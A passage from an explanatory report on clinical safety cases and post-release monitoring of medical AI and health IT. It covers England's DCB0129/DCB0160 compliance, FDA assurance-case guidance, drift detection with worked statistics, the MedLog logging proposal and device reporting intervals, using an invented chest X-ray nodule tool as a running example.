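The law could eventually change that. The NHS's *What are mandatory Information Standards* explains that an organisation with a duty to "have regard" to a standard must consider it but may depart from it with a justification. A hospital that has never looked at DCB0160 does not meet even this weaker duty.

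The duty to comply, in force since July 2025, does not apply to standards published earlier. According to BIVDA's *NHS* (2025), a notice from a trade association for diagnostics companies, those standards, including the current DCB0129 and DCB0160, keep the weaker duty until they are revoked or republished under the new powers. HSSIB, however, reports that existing standards will cease to be valid after July 2027. NHS England mentions no such date in the information it published with its consultation.

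The NHS Standard Contract also requires compliance with both standards, and NHS bodies must meet mandatory information standards as a condition of their provider licence. These obligations may matter more to hospital managers than the wording of the Act, but they too work only if someone checks compliance.

Since February 2026, Part 9 of the *Health and Social Care Act 2012* has allowed standards to bind anyone who markets or supplies IT for health or adult social care in England, even free of charge. A minister who suspects that a supplier is breaking a standard can ask it to comply and to prove that it has done so, giving it at least 28 days. The minister can also publish the suspicion after giving the supplier a chance to respond. Regulations can set up an accreditation scheme for products.

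The government had done little with these powers by July 2026. HCR Law's *HealthTech regulation* (2026), published that month, reported that the published standards looked much as they had in 2024 and that there was no sign of the regulations needed for accreditation. The powers will help a hospital with an uncooperative supplier only after NHS England republishes DCB0129 and names suppliers among those who must follow it.

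### How many systems have a safety case

For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England to measure compliance. These were hospital and other provider trusts, ambulance trusts, and the integrated care boards that plan local services. Of the 204 that replied, 178 reported a total of 14,747 deployments of digital technology. The researchers counted a product once for each organisation using it, because DCB0160 requires each organisation to have its own safety case for the product.

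| Safety case reports on record | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer's and deploying organisation's | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| Deploying organisation's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some organisations did not answer every question. The average organisation had both reports for 34.7% of its systems. That is twice the overall share of 17.3%, because organisations with more software tended to comply less. Thirteen organisations had both reports for everything they used, and the largest of these had 50 systems.

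The study's best-known figure, that more than 10,000 deployments have no safety case, is an extrapolation. Organisations that answered all the questions reported 8,536 deployments, of which 5,982 had no safety case. Organisations also differed in what they counted. Provider trusts reported between 3 and 1,115 systems, and one organisation counted only its "five core" record systems as in scope. If that organisation had safety cases for all five, it would score 100%, while a trust with cases for 100 of its 500 listed systems would score 20% despite having done far more work.

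Suppliers may hold some of the missing reports, since one organisation said it expected suppliers to comply but did not record whether they had. The researchers also used the standards' original, broad definition of health IT, so some of the systems may fall outside the narrower scope in NHS Digital's guidance. These problems make the exact percentages uncertain, but they probably could not account for a gap of 70%.

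Much of the gap comes from old software. *NHS trusts warned that 'legacy debt' could pose patient safety risk* (Digital Health News, January 2025) reports a warning from a national council of clinical safety officers about systems that hospitals had used for years without a safety case. The council's chair thought full compliance was unlikely to be achievable in many cases. He suggested scoring each old system for risk and writing safety cases for those that stood out as high-risk. The article also cites a BBC investigation that found 126 instances of serious harm linked to IT problems at 31 trusts, including three deaths, but it does not say whether the systems involved had safety cases.

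The council argued that an old system that had run for years without trouble probably carried less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues dispute this, because software faults can stay hidden for years. An error in one version of QRISK2, a heart disease risk calculator, went undetected for seven years and affected at least 260,000 people. The council's plan still seems more practical, provided that whoever scores the risk does not treat years without a reported incident as proof of safety.

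Hospitals also have too few people to do the work. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, an August 2026 press release on a follow-up study, reports that trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average. The average provider trust in the original survey had 107 systems. If a full-time officer works 220 days a year, 1.3 officers would have less than three days a year for each system, including new ones that need a complete safety case. Free-text answers suggested that 1.3 was too high, because most officers fit the role around another job. Officers typically receive only 9 to 12 hours of training before they qualify.

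### Whether the safety cases are any good

The freedom of information study counted reports without examining their contents. Oskrochi and colleagues warn that some safety cases are templates with minor changes, or copies from another organisation that do not fit the local setting.

They also point out that the standards do not define a good safety case or provide a way to audit one. HSSIB's interviews suggest that an audit might look for reliance on root cause analysis, which traces a problem back to its underlying causes. Several manufacturers of prescribing software said that they use this method to assess safety concerns during development. A human factors specialist told the investigators that it may miss hazards, because it follows a single line from cause to effect and does not consider the system as a whole.

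A hospital can also test the software it has installed. HSSIB describes ePRaSE, an NHS programme that assesses how well a hospital's prescribing system catches dangerous prescriptions. Hospitals using the same manufacturer's product got markedly different results, mainly because they had configured and maintained it differently. A manufacturer's safety case cannot reveal such differences. Hospital safety cases and ePRaSE results both already exist, and it would be useful to check whether hospitals with better safety cases also do better on the test.

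### Infusion pumps in the United States

The FDA has tried a stronger check for one type of device, the infusion pump, which delivers drugs and fluids into a patient's body at a controlled rate. The FDA reads the argument before the pump goes on sale. Between 2005 and 2009 it received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, including deaths, and manufacturers issued 87 recalls. The FDA traced many of the problems to design and engineering, including software faults and confusing controls.

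In draft guidance published in April 2010, the FDA asked manufacturers to include an assurance case, another name for a safety case, when they applied for clearance of a new or changed pump. In the final version, published in December 2014, the agency asks manufacturers to cover hazards from software, electrical faults and user error.

Few pump makers had written a safety case before. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, a US standards body, published a guide to help them in 2014. Most of what manufacturers submit to the FDA is confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge how good the safety cases were or whether they helped reviewers find hazards they would have missed in an ordinary risk file.

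The FDA still asks for assurance cases for infusion pumps but has never required them for medical devices in general. Comparing recalls before and after the guidance would not show whether assurance cases worked, because the FDA also asked for better software testing and more studies of how people use the pumps. The American experience shows that a regulator can build safety arguments into its ordinary review, but it provides little evidence that patients benefited.

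### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who developed STPA, thinks safety cases give engineers the wrong goal. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will fall into *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. They will find such evidence for almost any system, including a dangerous one. She wants analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe, early enough to change the design, because a safety case written at the end of a project can only describe decisions that nobody will reopen. She also points out that hardly anyone has tested whether safety cases prevent accidents.

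The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. It had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who wrote it had missed the danger that caused the fire and had treated the work as paperwork. They assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The safety officers made a similar argument about old hospital software.

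The same bias could easily affect the invented hospital. Goal 4 in its argument is that radiologists read every X-ray in full before they see the tool's marks. A team looking for support would audit first readings on weekday afternoons, when an auditor is available, and would probably find the claim true. If the team were trying to disprove the claim, it would audit on a Sunday night, when exceptions are more likely.

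### Replies to the criticism

Defenders of safety cases accept much of this and propose ways to make approval harder to get. One is independent review by someone who gains nothing from approval. In Britain's nuclear industry, where safety cases began, a regulator assesses them and can refuse permission to operate. The English health standards have no equivalent, since both safety officers work for organisations that usually want the product to go live. An independent reviewer can still be careless. Haddon-Cave found that the outside adviser on the Nimrod's safety case had failed to examine it properly.

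Another remedy is to write down the reasons the argument might fail, which safety engineers call *defeaters*. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University developed this into a method called eliminative argumentation. Confidence in a claim grows only as the team rules out reasons to doubt it. For Goal 4, one defeater would be "night staff reveal the marks at once because they are short of time". The team must then find evidence against it, change the design or record it as an open doubt. This makes Leveson's search for danger part of the safety case, although a team that wants approval can still choose defeaters that are easy to dismiss.

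In a *confidence assessment*, the team estimates how sure it is of each part of the argument. The invented hospital's claim about missed nodules (Goal 2) depends on four smaller goals and an assumption. If the team is 95% confident in each of the five, and they are independent, its confidence that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the five are related, the figure could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. For example, a busy night could make several fail together. The calculation also leaves out hazards nobody has thought of. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed published methods for such calculations in 2017 and showed that the methods could produce implausible results. Confidence assessment is most useful for finding the weakest goal, which does not require a precise total.

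None of these remedies supplies the evidence that Leveson says is lacking. There appears to be no controlled comparison of harm to patients with and without safety cases. One reason may be that the effect is hard to measure when most organisations, judging by the English compliance figures, do not follow the practice.

### Language models as authors and reviewers

Language models could reduce the work of writing and reviewing safety cases, and researchers have begun to test them on both tasks. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) addresses the length of safety cases, which run to several hundred pages in some industries. The researchers turned review criteria into formal rules that an argument either meets or breaks, then used the rules to write prompts that ask a model to review arguments in goal structuring notation. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) proposes a framework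 for medical devices that ties a model's output to evidence. It cites earlier experiments in which models looked for hazards, derived safety requirements and suggested defeaters.

A model that follows such rules could quickly detect that the invented hospital never developed Goal 7, on the completeness of its hazard log. It might also flag Goal 4 for resting on a single audit. But if that audit covered only weekday afternoons and its report didn't mention this, a model that read only the documents could not discover it, however capable it was, and someone would still have to visit the department at night.

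Automated drafting could make Leveson's problem worse. A trust with dozens of missing safety cases could produce them all in a few days and look fully compliant in the next freedom of information survey, without anyone having examined how staff use the systems. Language models seem better suited to suggesting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the safety case. A team can dismiss a far-fetched defeater in a few minutes, but a false statement that a control works could stay in the safety case for years.

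### The review of the English standards

NHS England began reviewing DCB0129 and DCB0160 in December 2024. Digital Health News then expected stronger standards in 2025, but NHS England spent the first half of that year running its 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All of them wanted the standards to remain mandatory, and they concluded that no existing standard could replace the two. They widely supported lighter requirements for low-risk products and stricter ones for high-risk products. They considered current enforcement insufficient and wanted clearer consequences for organisations that ignore the standards.

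In the consultation, which opened on 29 June 2026, NHS England asked whether requirements should depend on a product's risk, whether to keep the safety officer role, and whether experienced people who are not registered professionals should be able to fill it. It did not propose new text. For old systems, the options ranged from applying the full requirements over a longer period to accepting a record of safe use as partial justification. The last option would add to the standards the assumption that failed in the Nimrod case, that past safe use is evidence of safety, so it would need a strict test of whether the record could have revealed the hazard.

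The layout of the questionnaire may leave AI with new guidance but no new requirements, even though every focus group named AI as a gap. NHS England says that changes to the requirements will probably come from answers to the second section, which covers scope, risk tiers, documents and the safety officer's role. The questions on AI, old systems and compliance are all in the third section, on guidance and support.

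For prescribing software, HSSIB recommends expert-led external checks on whether organisations follow the standards, and it wants the CQC to include continued compliance with DCB0160 in its assessments. These recommendations would address the lack of oversight more directly than revising the documents again. HSSIB also heard that staff cuts were affecting digital teams and that the national bodies' future resources were uncertain.

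NHS England has promised a report on the responses, setting out how it proposes to revise the standards. It appears not to have published the report by early December 2026. If HSSIB is right that the current versions lapse after July 2027, NHS England has about seven months to replace them.

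## Measuring performance after release

The invented hospital approves its safety case using evidence gathered before the nodule tool goes live. The argument depends mainly on the share of nodules that the tool marks and the share of the rest that radiologists catch. Either figure can fall while the documents stay the same, for example if the hospital buys new X-ray machines or radiologists come to trust the marks. In a 2025 request for comments, the FDA named changes in clinical practice, patients, input data and healthcare infrastructure as causes of drift, according to *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

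Hospitals and manufacturers have five main ways to check a system once it is in use:

| Method | Data needed | What it catches | What it misses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing outputs with later diagnoses | Follow-up scans, biopsies or cancer records | A fall in accuracy, whatever its cause | Errors in patients who never return | Months or years |
| Monitoring inputs | Machine types, image settings, patients' ages, gaps in the data | New equipment, different patients, broken data links | Errors on inputs that look normal | Hours to weeks |
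| Clinician review of sampled outputs | A sample of outputs, the source material and reviewers' time | Common errors | Rare errors, and those the reviewers would make too | Days to weeks |
| Re-running a fixed benchmark | Stored cases with known answers | Changes in the software | Changes in patients, equipment or staff | Hours |
| Tracking overrides and subgroup results | Users' responses to each output, and patients' characteristics | Changes in how people use the tool, and groups it serves badly | Errors that users accept, and problems in very small groups | Days for overrides, often months for subgroups |

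### How long a fall in accuracy can stay hidden

The invented hospital sees 400 nodules a year, or about 33 a month. The tool's *sensitivity*, the share of nodules it marks, is 90%. A month's result will vary by chance, and the *standard error* measures by how much:

standard error = √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ number of nodules)

For 33 nodules, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 33), or about 5 percentage points. For the 100 nodules in a quarter, it is 3 points.

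If sensitivity fell to 80%, the tool would leave about seven nodules a month unmarked instead of about three. If the hospital investigated every month with seven or more, it would detect the fall in only half of the months. About once every two years, it would also investigate a tool whose sensitivity was still 90%. Quarterly figures are much more reliable. If the hospital investigated every quarter with 16 or more unmarked nodules, it would detect the fall in 87% of quarters and raise a false alarm in 4% of quarters when sensitivity was still 90%.

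This calculation assumes that the hospital knows about every nodule when the quarter ends. A CT scan can confirm a marked nodule within weeks, but a nodule that both the tool and the radiologist missed is found only when the patient has another scan or becomes ill. If the hospital waits six months for those cases, it will not detect a drop in the tool's performance that began on 1 January until the end of September. By then the tool will have left 60 nodules unmarked instead of the expected 30. If radiologists find half of the unmarked nodules, 15 more patients than expected will have gone home with a missed nodule.

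A hospital that measures performance before any missed nodules have been found will get a misleading result. The next table shows what it would know about 100 nodules at that point.

| Tool's sensitivity | Radiologists' catch rate | Marked by the tool | Found only by radiologists | Still unknown | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 90 | 5 | 5 | 95% |
| 80% | 50% | 80 | 10 | 10 | 89% |
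| 80% | 25% | 80 | 5 | 15 | 94% |

In the last row, the tool has become less accurate and radiologists rely on it more, so three times as many patients go home with a missed nodule as in the first row. Yet the apparent sensitivity is almost the same, and radiologists add five nodules of their own in both rows. To tell these situations apart, the hospital has to measure the catch rate separately by repeating its test with old X-rays at regular intervals.

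### Monitoring the inputs

Input monitoring is faster because it needs no diagnoses, and the hospital takes more than 3,300 X-rays a month. The hospital can also count the tool's marks without waiting for diagnoses. If the tool normally marks 10% of X-rays and a change to the X-ray machines raised this to 14%, the hospital could see the difference within a week. But a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would remove only about three marks a month out of 330, which is well within normal variation. A steady number of marks is therefore poor evidence that the tool still finds nodules.

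*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave much lower risk scores when one of its inputs was out of date. The model, BEACON, warns intensive care staff at the University Hospital of Bern of circulatory and respiratory failure, and the study covered 114 days and 212 patient admissions. One of BEACON's inputs is blood lactate. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could take the falling score as a sign of recovery when nobody had measured the patient's lactate since the day before.

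The developers had suspected such an effect, but a test on past data showed only a minor one. That test excluded moments when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing, which is when the problem is worst. A monitor that tracked the age of each measurement could have triggered an alert immediately, but someone would have had to think of including it.

Noori and colleagues also measured a temporary drift in a model that predicts which patients will miss appointments at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York. They used *AUROC*, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a patient who has the event than to one who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC was 0.646 over eight months, but it fell by up to 0.084 during storms, floods and heat waves. The researchers found these drops, which a monthly average could easily have hidden,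 by linking the predictions to weather records.

### Reviewing samples and repeating benchmarks

Reviewing a sample works best when errors are common. At the error rates reported for experimental note-takers, about one note in eight would contain a major hallucination. Clinicians who checked 100 notes a month would expect to find 12 or 13 of these and would notice if the number doubled. Unmarked nodules are much rarer, so a sample of 100 X-rays from the invented hospital would usually contain none. The hospital could sample patients whose later CT scan showed a nodule, but it would again have to wait for those scans.

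AI may make larger samples affordable. The FDA has awarded the company Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to develop a "jury" of language models that grades AI-written radiology reports across 1 million examinations (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). Models on the jury could miss the same things as the model they grade, so people would still need to check some of the grades.

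A fixed benchmark is most useful when the software changes. After an update, the hospital can run a stored set of X-rays through the new version and list every nodule that only the old version marked. This comparison is quick and exact for those X-rays, but it doesn't measure how the software performs on new patients or machines.

Generative AI makes benchmarks harder to interpret because its answers can vary even when nothing has changed. A hospital system in San Diego uses a language model to answer questions about patients' records for a report on the quality of sepsis care. Noori and colleagues compared the model's repeated answers to the same question about the same patient and found that they agreed 95.4% of the time on average. Agreement was 98.9% on whether a patient had refused treatment, but 88.4% on whether a patient had severe sepsis. A benchmark for such a model should run each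 case several times, or chance variation could be mistaken for drift. High agreement does not guarantee accuracy, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

### Overrides and subgroup results

An *override* happens when a user rejects or changes the software's output. Overrides are quick to count but hard to interpret. In Ho Chi Minh City, Noori and colleagues monitored a model that uses a wearable sensor to predict when tetanus will get worse. Clinicians were more likely to ignore its alerts about the sickest patients, perhaps because they could already see how ill those patients were. For one patient, they dismissed or doubted five alerts in the six hours before the disease reached its most severe grade. Anyone who counted every override as a model error would have counted those five alerts as errors.

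Users' responses to an alarm can also change the outcome. In Bern, staff ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of BEACON's circulatory alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen periods. They may have been reacting to the alarm or have noticed the same deterioration themselves. If an alarm leads to treatment that prevents circulatory failure, a later comparison with outcomes will count the alarm as false. A hospital that judged the model only by outcomes might then switch off a useful warning.

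Results for separate groups can show problems that are not visible in the average. BEACON's AUROC for circulatory failure was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. For respiratory failure, it was 0.97 for patients under 50 but 0.82 for those 65 or older.

Noori and colleagues tracked the gap between women and men over 18-day periods with a *cumulative sum* (CUSUM). This method adds up deviations from the expected result, so a small but persistent change eventually sets off an alarm. In one period the gap for circulatory failure reached 0.311, and the cumulative sum rose to 0.231, just above the alarm threshold of 0.225. The sum then fell, and they concluded that the spike probably came from the small number of patients in each period.

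That explanation is plausible, because the study included only 64 women, or about 10 per period on average. But a lasting problem would have looked the same at first. A hospital should decide in advance who will investigate such an alarm and whether staff may keep using the model in the meantime.

The invented hospital would have the same difficulty with portable X-rays. If 80 of its 400 nodules a year appear on them, only 20 will appear in a quarter, and the standard error is nearly 7 points.

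### The log that a later investigation needs

Suppose a patient returns to the invented hospital with lung cancer, and doctors can see the nodule on an X-ray from ten months earlier. To find out what went wrong, investigators need to know what the tool received, what it displayed and what the radiologist did. Noori and colleagues propose a standard record for this purpose, called MedLog, with nine fields for every run of a model. For this X-ray, it might contain:

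| MedLog field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Header | Time of the run and a unique event number |
| Model | The tool's version and a link to its documentation |
| User | The program that ran the tool and the radiologist who opened the X-ray |
| Target | The patient's record number |
| Inputs | A link to the exact image that the tool received |
| Internal artifacts | The tool's scores for each area, including those too low to produce a mark |
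| Outputs | No nodule marked |
| Outcomes | The radiologist's report, the times at which they viewed the marks and completed their first reading, and the CT result ten months later |
| Feedback | Any comment from the radiologist |

The internal scores could show whether the model had missed the nodule completely or scored it just below the threshold for marking it. The two times would show whether the radiologist had read the X-ray before seeing the tool's output, as the safety case assumes.

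MedLog creates a record when a run starts and adds to it later, so a failed run is still recorded and a diagnosis can be added months afterwards. But an X-ray that never reached the tool would have no record. The hospital would have to compare the log with its list of all X-rays to find those cases.

MedLog lets hospitals save storage by keeping detailed records for only a sample of runs, or for a shorter time. This could leave investigators without the details of the X-ray they need. The invented hospital has only 40,000 runs a year, compared with 2.9 million records in eight months at Mount Sinai, so it could probably keep every record for several years. It would have to restrict access, because the log identifies patients and shows how individual clinicians work.

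The four deployments show that this kind of logging is practical and can reveal problems, but the researchers did not test whether it reduces harm. They describe one change to care that resulted from the logging. In Bern, 16.5% of BEACON's alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already watching patients closely, so the hospital stopped sending those alarms to doctors. Alarms in that hour were about as frequent for patients who stayed stable as for those who later deteriorated, which suggests that the alarms were of little use. Some were for patients who did deteriorate, however, so a safety case would need to explain how staff would recognise those patients without the alarms.

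### Accepting more uncertainty before release

A regulator might let a product go on sale with less evidence if monitoring after release works well. The FDA raises this possibility in its discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Very few manufacturers have tested this so far. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, but apparently none uses generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

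The discussion paper rates risk on two scales: how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Before release, a manufacturer would test the product on benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical settings. One option is *shadow deployment*, in which the software runs on current patients' data but does not affect their care. After release, the options include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples and monitoring for drift.

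The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks at release in return for stronger monitoring, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It also asks how manufacturers should share the monitoring with hospitals, clinicians and others, and how they should detect changes to a foundation model that another company controls. Such a change could alter a medical product even if its manufacturer did nothing, so the manufacturer would need to repeat its benchmarks on a schedule as well as after its own updates.

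*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, supports the exchange. It argues that a study before release tests one version of a product in one group of patients, while monitoring finds failures nobody could have predicted. It adds that paying for such studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics has a commercial interest in cheaper approval, but its first argument fits what happened in Bern, where the test on past data missed most of the lactate problem.

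The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues more cautiously, on behalf of business, that requirements should rise gradually with risk and take account of controls after release. It also asks the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would provide reliable enough evidence. For the invented tool, three months of shadow deployment would cover about 100 nodules without exposing any patient to its errors. However, the hospital could not measure how much radiologists would come to rely on the tool's marks, because the radiologists would not see them.

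There are also reasons to doubt that the exchange would work. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that earlier FDA guidance already allowed later data to fill some gaps in the evidence, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. She also thinks the proposed controls after release may require new legal powers. Without those powers, the FDA could accept weaker evidence at the start and have no reliable way to make companies provide the rest. Abulibdeh and colleagues found posted trial results for very few existing devices, which adds to the doubt.

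The most serious problem is delay, and neither of the FDA's two scales accounts for how long an error stays hidden. Clinicians using a note-taker can compare drafts with recordings and find a new fault within days, so accepting some uncertainty at release may be reasonable if they review every draft. A fall in the nodule tool's sensitivity could take nine months to show, and monitoring cannot undo the harm to patients whose cancer has grown in the meantime. The manufacturer of such a tool should have to provide strong evidence before release, however good its monitoring plan.

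The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The discussion paper changes no rules, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed several years later.

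### Combining results from several hospitals

Hospitals could detect a general fall in accuracy sooner by combining their results. Ten hospitals the size of the invented one would see about 333 nodules a month, which would reduce the standard error to less than 2 points. If sensitivity fell to 80% at all ten, one month's figures would show it clearly once the diagnoses were known. But if it fell to 80% at only one hospital, the combined figure would drop from 90% to 89%, too little for anyone to notice, so each hospital's results also need separate attention. The American Medical Informatics Association recommended sharing data between institutions in its response to the FDA's 2025 request (AMIA, *Washington Download*, 2025).

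On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a US non-profit that evaluates medical devices, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use across hospitals. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the project at a conference on 18 November. ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help develop the method, but he did not name any participants or give a timetable or the contract's value, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

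ECRI also runs a confidential network for reporting problems with medical technology. It started the network in 1972 and has extended it to AI errors and near misses. Its experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a danger, they warn manufacturers, care providers and regulators. These reports can reveal a fault that routine measurements miss, but they depend on someone noticing it.

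In an ECRI survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Another 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to estimate how common AI errors are, but the share who were unsure suggests that many organisations lack a reliable way to detect them.

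Schabacker also asked who has the authority to act when a device goes wrong. The invented hospital should name the people who can switch the nodule tool off at once, suspend it across the department and decide when it is safe to use again. If a fault appears on a Sunday night, someone who can switch the tool off has to be on duty.

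## When a safety case must be updated

A safety case describes one version of a system in one setting, so it goes out of date when either changes. Manufacturers and hospitals need to review it on fixed dates and also reopen it whenever a *trigger*, such as a software update, casts doubt on part of the argument. A fixed review can pick up slow changes that nobody noticed at the time, but a sudden drop in performance can harm patients before the next one. If the invented nodule tool's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% the day after a yearly review, and radiologists still found half of the unmarked nodules, 20 more patients than expected would go home with a missed nodule before the next review.

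### Fixed dates in device law

Device law sets deadlines for a manufacturer to report on its device, but none for revising the safety case. The reports summarise post-market surveillance, the manufacturer's systematic collection and analysis of data on a device after it goes on sale. The EU and Great Britain both sort devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk, and the class determines the type of report and how often it is due.

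| Class | Report | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Post-market surveillance report | When necessary | Within 3 years of going on sale, then at least every 3 years |
| IIa | Periodic safety update report | When necessary, and at least every 2 years | Within 2 years, then at least every 2 years |
| IIb and III | Periodic safety update report | At least every year | Within 1 year, then at least every year |

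Article 86 of the EU device regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), sets the EU intervals for classes IIa to III. *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (2024), which took effect on 16 June 2025, set the British ones. Under the MHRA's guidance on implementing those regulations (2025), the first deadline for devices already on sale by then runs from that date, so manufacturers of class IIb and III devices had until 16 June 2026 to write their first reports.

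Almost all medical device software in the EU falls into class IIa or higher, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. The invented tool would probably be in class IIb or III, because a missed cancer can cause serious harm or death, so its manufacturer would have to report every year. The same tool could be in a lower class if it reached the British market under the UK's older classification rules. Its manufacturer would then have two or three years to write the first report, although the danger to patients would be the same.

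The EU may soon relax its schedule. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2025) would let manufacturers of class IIb and III devices update their reports after the first year and then every two years, or when there is a significant change. Class IIa manufacturers would update theirs only when necessary, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic devices regulations* (2025). Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos sanitarios* (2026) reports that the European Parliament planned to vote on the simplification in December 2026. The current intervals apply until the Parliament and the member states agree on a final text.

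A manufacturer would still have to monitor its device if reports were less frequent. But a hospital that waited for the report before reviewing its own safety case could miss 40 extra nodules over two years, instead of 20 over one year.

### Using a report as a review date

A British periodic safety update report must contain the manufacturer's current risk analysis, any preventive or corrective action it has taken, and a description of the people the device is used on. A hospital can check each of these against its own documents. A new risk in the analysis may belong in the hazard log, and a corrective action may replace one of the hospital's controls. If most of the people described are much younger than the hospital's patients, the manufacturer's results may not apply at that hospital. A report on a class I device is less useful because it only has to summarise the surveillance findings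 and describe the actions taken.

The hospital has no automatic right to either report. The manufacturer sends a periodic safety update report to the body that certifies the device, if there is one, and must give the MHRA a copy within three working days of a request. A hospital that wants to use the report should write a right of access into its contract and schedule its own review for soon after the report arrives.

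The hospital should also check which products the figures cover. A manufacturer may write one report for a group of similar devices, and the MHRA asks in its guidance for each device's performance to be shown separately. Different variants can still count as the same device, so the hospital should ask for results for the version it uses.

Manufacturers can also stop updating the reports while a device is still in use, because the duty to update them ends with the stated lifetime of the last device sold. The MHRA notes that hospitals may keep large imaging systems for longer than that. It encourages manufacturers to continue collecting data but can't require it.

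### Intervals that English organisations choose

DCB0129 and DCB0160 require each organisation to apply its risk management process to every modification of a live system. They set no calendar interval for reviewing a safety case, so each organisation chooses its own in the clinical risk management plan.

How often organisations update their safety cases varies widely. Patients Know Best, a company that gives patients online access to their records, updates its clinical safety report every month to cover its latest releases, and its clinical safety officer signs it off. Concentric Health's *DCB0160 clinical safety case report*, a part-written report for hospitals that use its consent forms, commits the hospital to an annual review of its own hazard log and report, and of any updates the company has made to its versions.

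Both intervals make sense for the organisations that set them, but they could work badly together. If a supplier revised its safety case every month and the hospital read it once a year, the hospital could go almost a year without noticing a new control that its own staff had to carry out. The supplier should tell the hospital about such controls straight away. Under some contracts, NHS England requires suppliers to mark hazard log updates with version numbers or timestamps, which makes changes easier to find.

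### Which parts to reopen

A trigger rarely makes the whole safety case obsolete. The next table uses the goals in the invented hospital's argument to show where the hospital would start updating.

| Trigger | Parts to reopen |
|---|---|
| New software version with the same model | The version stated in the context; connections to the viewer and patient record; the alert that the tool has not run (Goal 5) |
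| Retrained model | The share of nodules marked (Goal 3); the radiologists' catch rate; training on the nodules that the tool tends to miss |
| New patient group or site | The scope of the main claim (Goal 1); the share of nodules marked; the completeness of the hazard log (Goal 7) |
| Changed workflow or staffing | The full first reading (Goal 4); the catch rate; any control that depends on a particular member of staff |
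| New X-ray machines or IT systems | The share of nodules marked; matching of images to patients; the alert that the tool has not run |
| Breached performance threshold | The goal that the figure supports, and every goal above it |

*A retrained model* affects the hospital's reader test as well as the software test. Suppose that retraining raises the invented tool's sensitivity from 90% to 92%, so it leaves 32 nodules a year unmarked instead of 40. The hospital had found that radiologists caught 50% of unmarked nodules, but it tested them on nodules that the old version missed. The remaining 32 may be harder to see. If radiologists catch only 35% of them, they will miss about 21 a year, one more than before. The hospital therefore has to repeat its reader test with nodules that the new version misses.

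The new version may also make different mistakes. On a stored set of 200 nodules, the old version might mark 180 and the new version 184, with 14 newly marked and 10 newly missed. If all 10 lie behind the heart, the team has a new cause of missed nodules to add to the hazard log, even though the new version marks more nodules overall.

*A new site* can undermine the argument even if the software doesn't change. At the invented hospital, one in every 100 X-rays shows a nodule. If the tool makes one false mark in every 10 X-rays, radiologists there see about 11 false marks for every correct one. Suppose the hospital extends the tool to a clinic that takes 10,000 X-rays a year, only 20 of which show a nodule. The clinic's radiologists would see 1,000 false marks and 18 correct ones, or about 56 false marks for every correct one. The assumption that radiologists act on every correct mark would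 be much harder to defend at the clinic.

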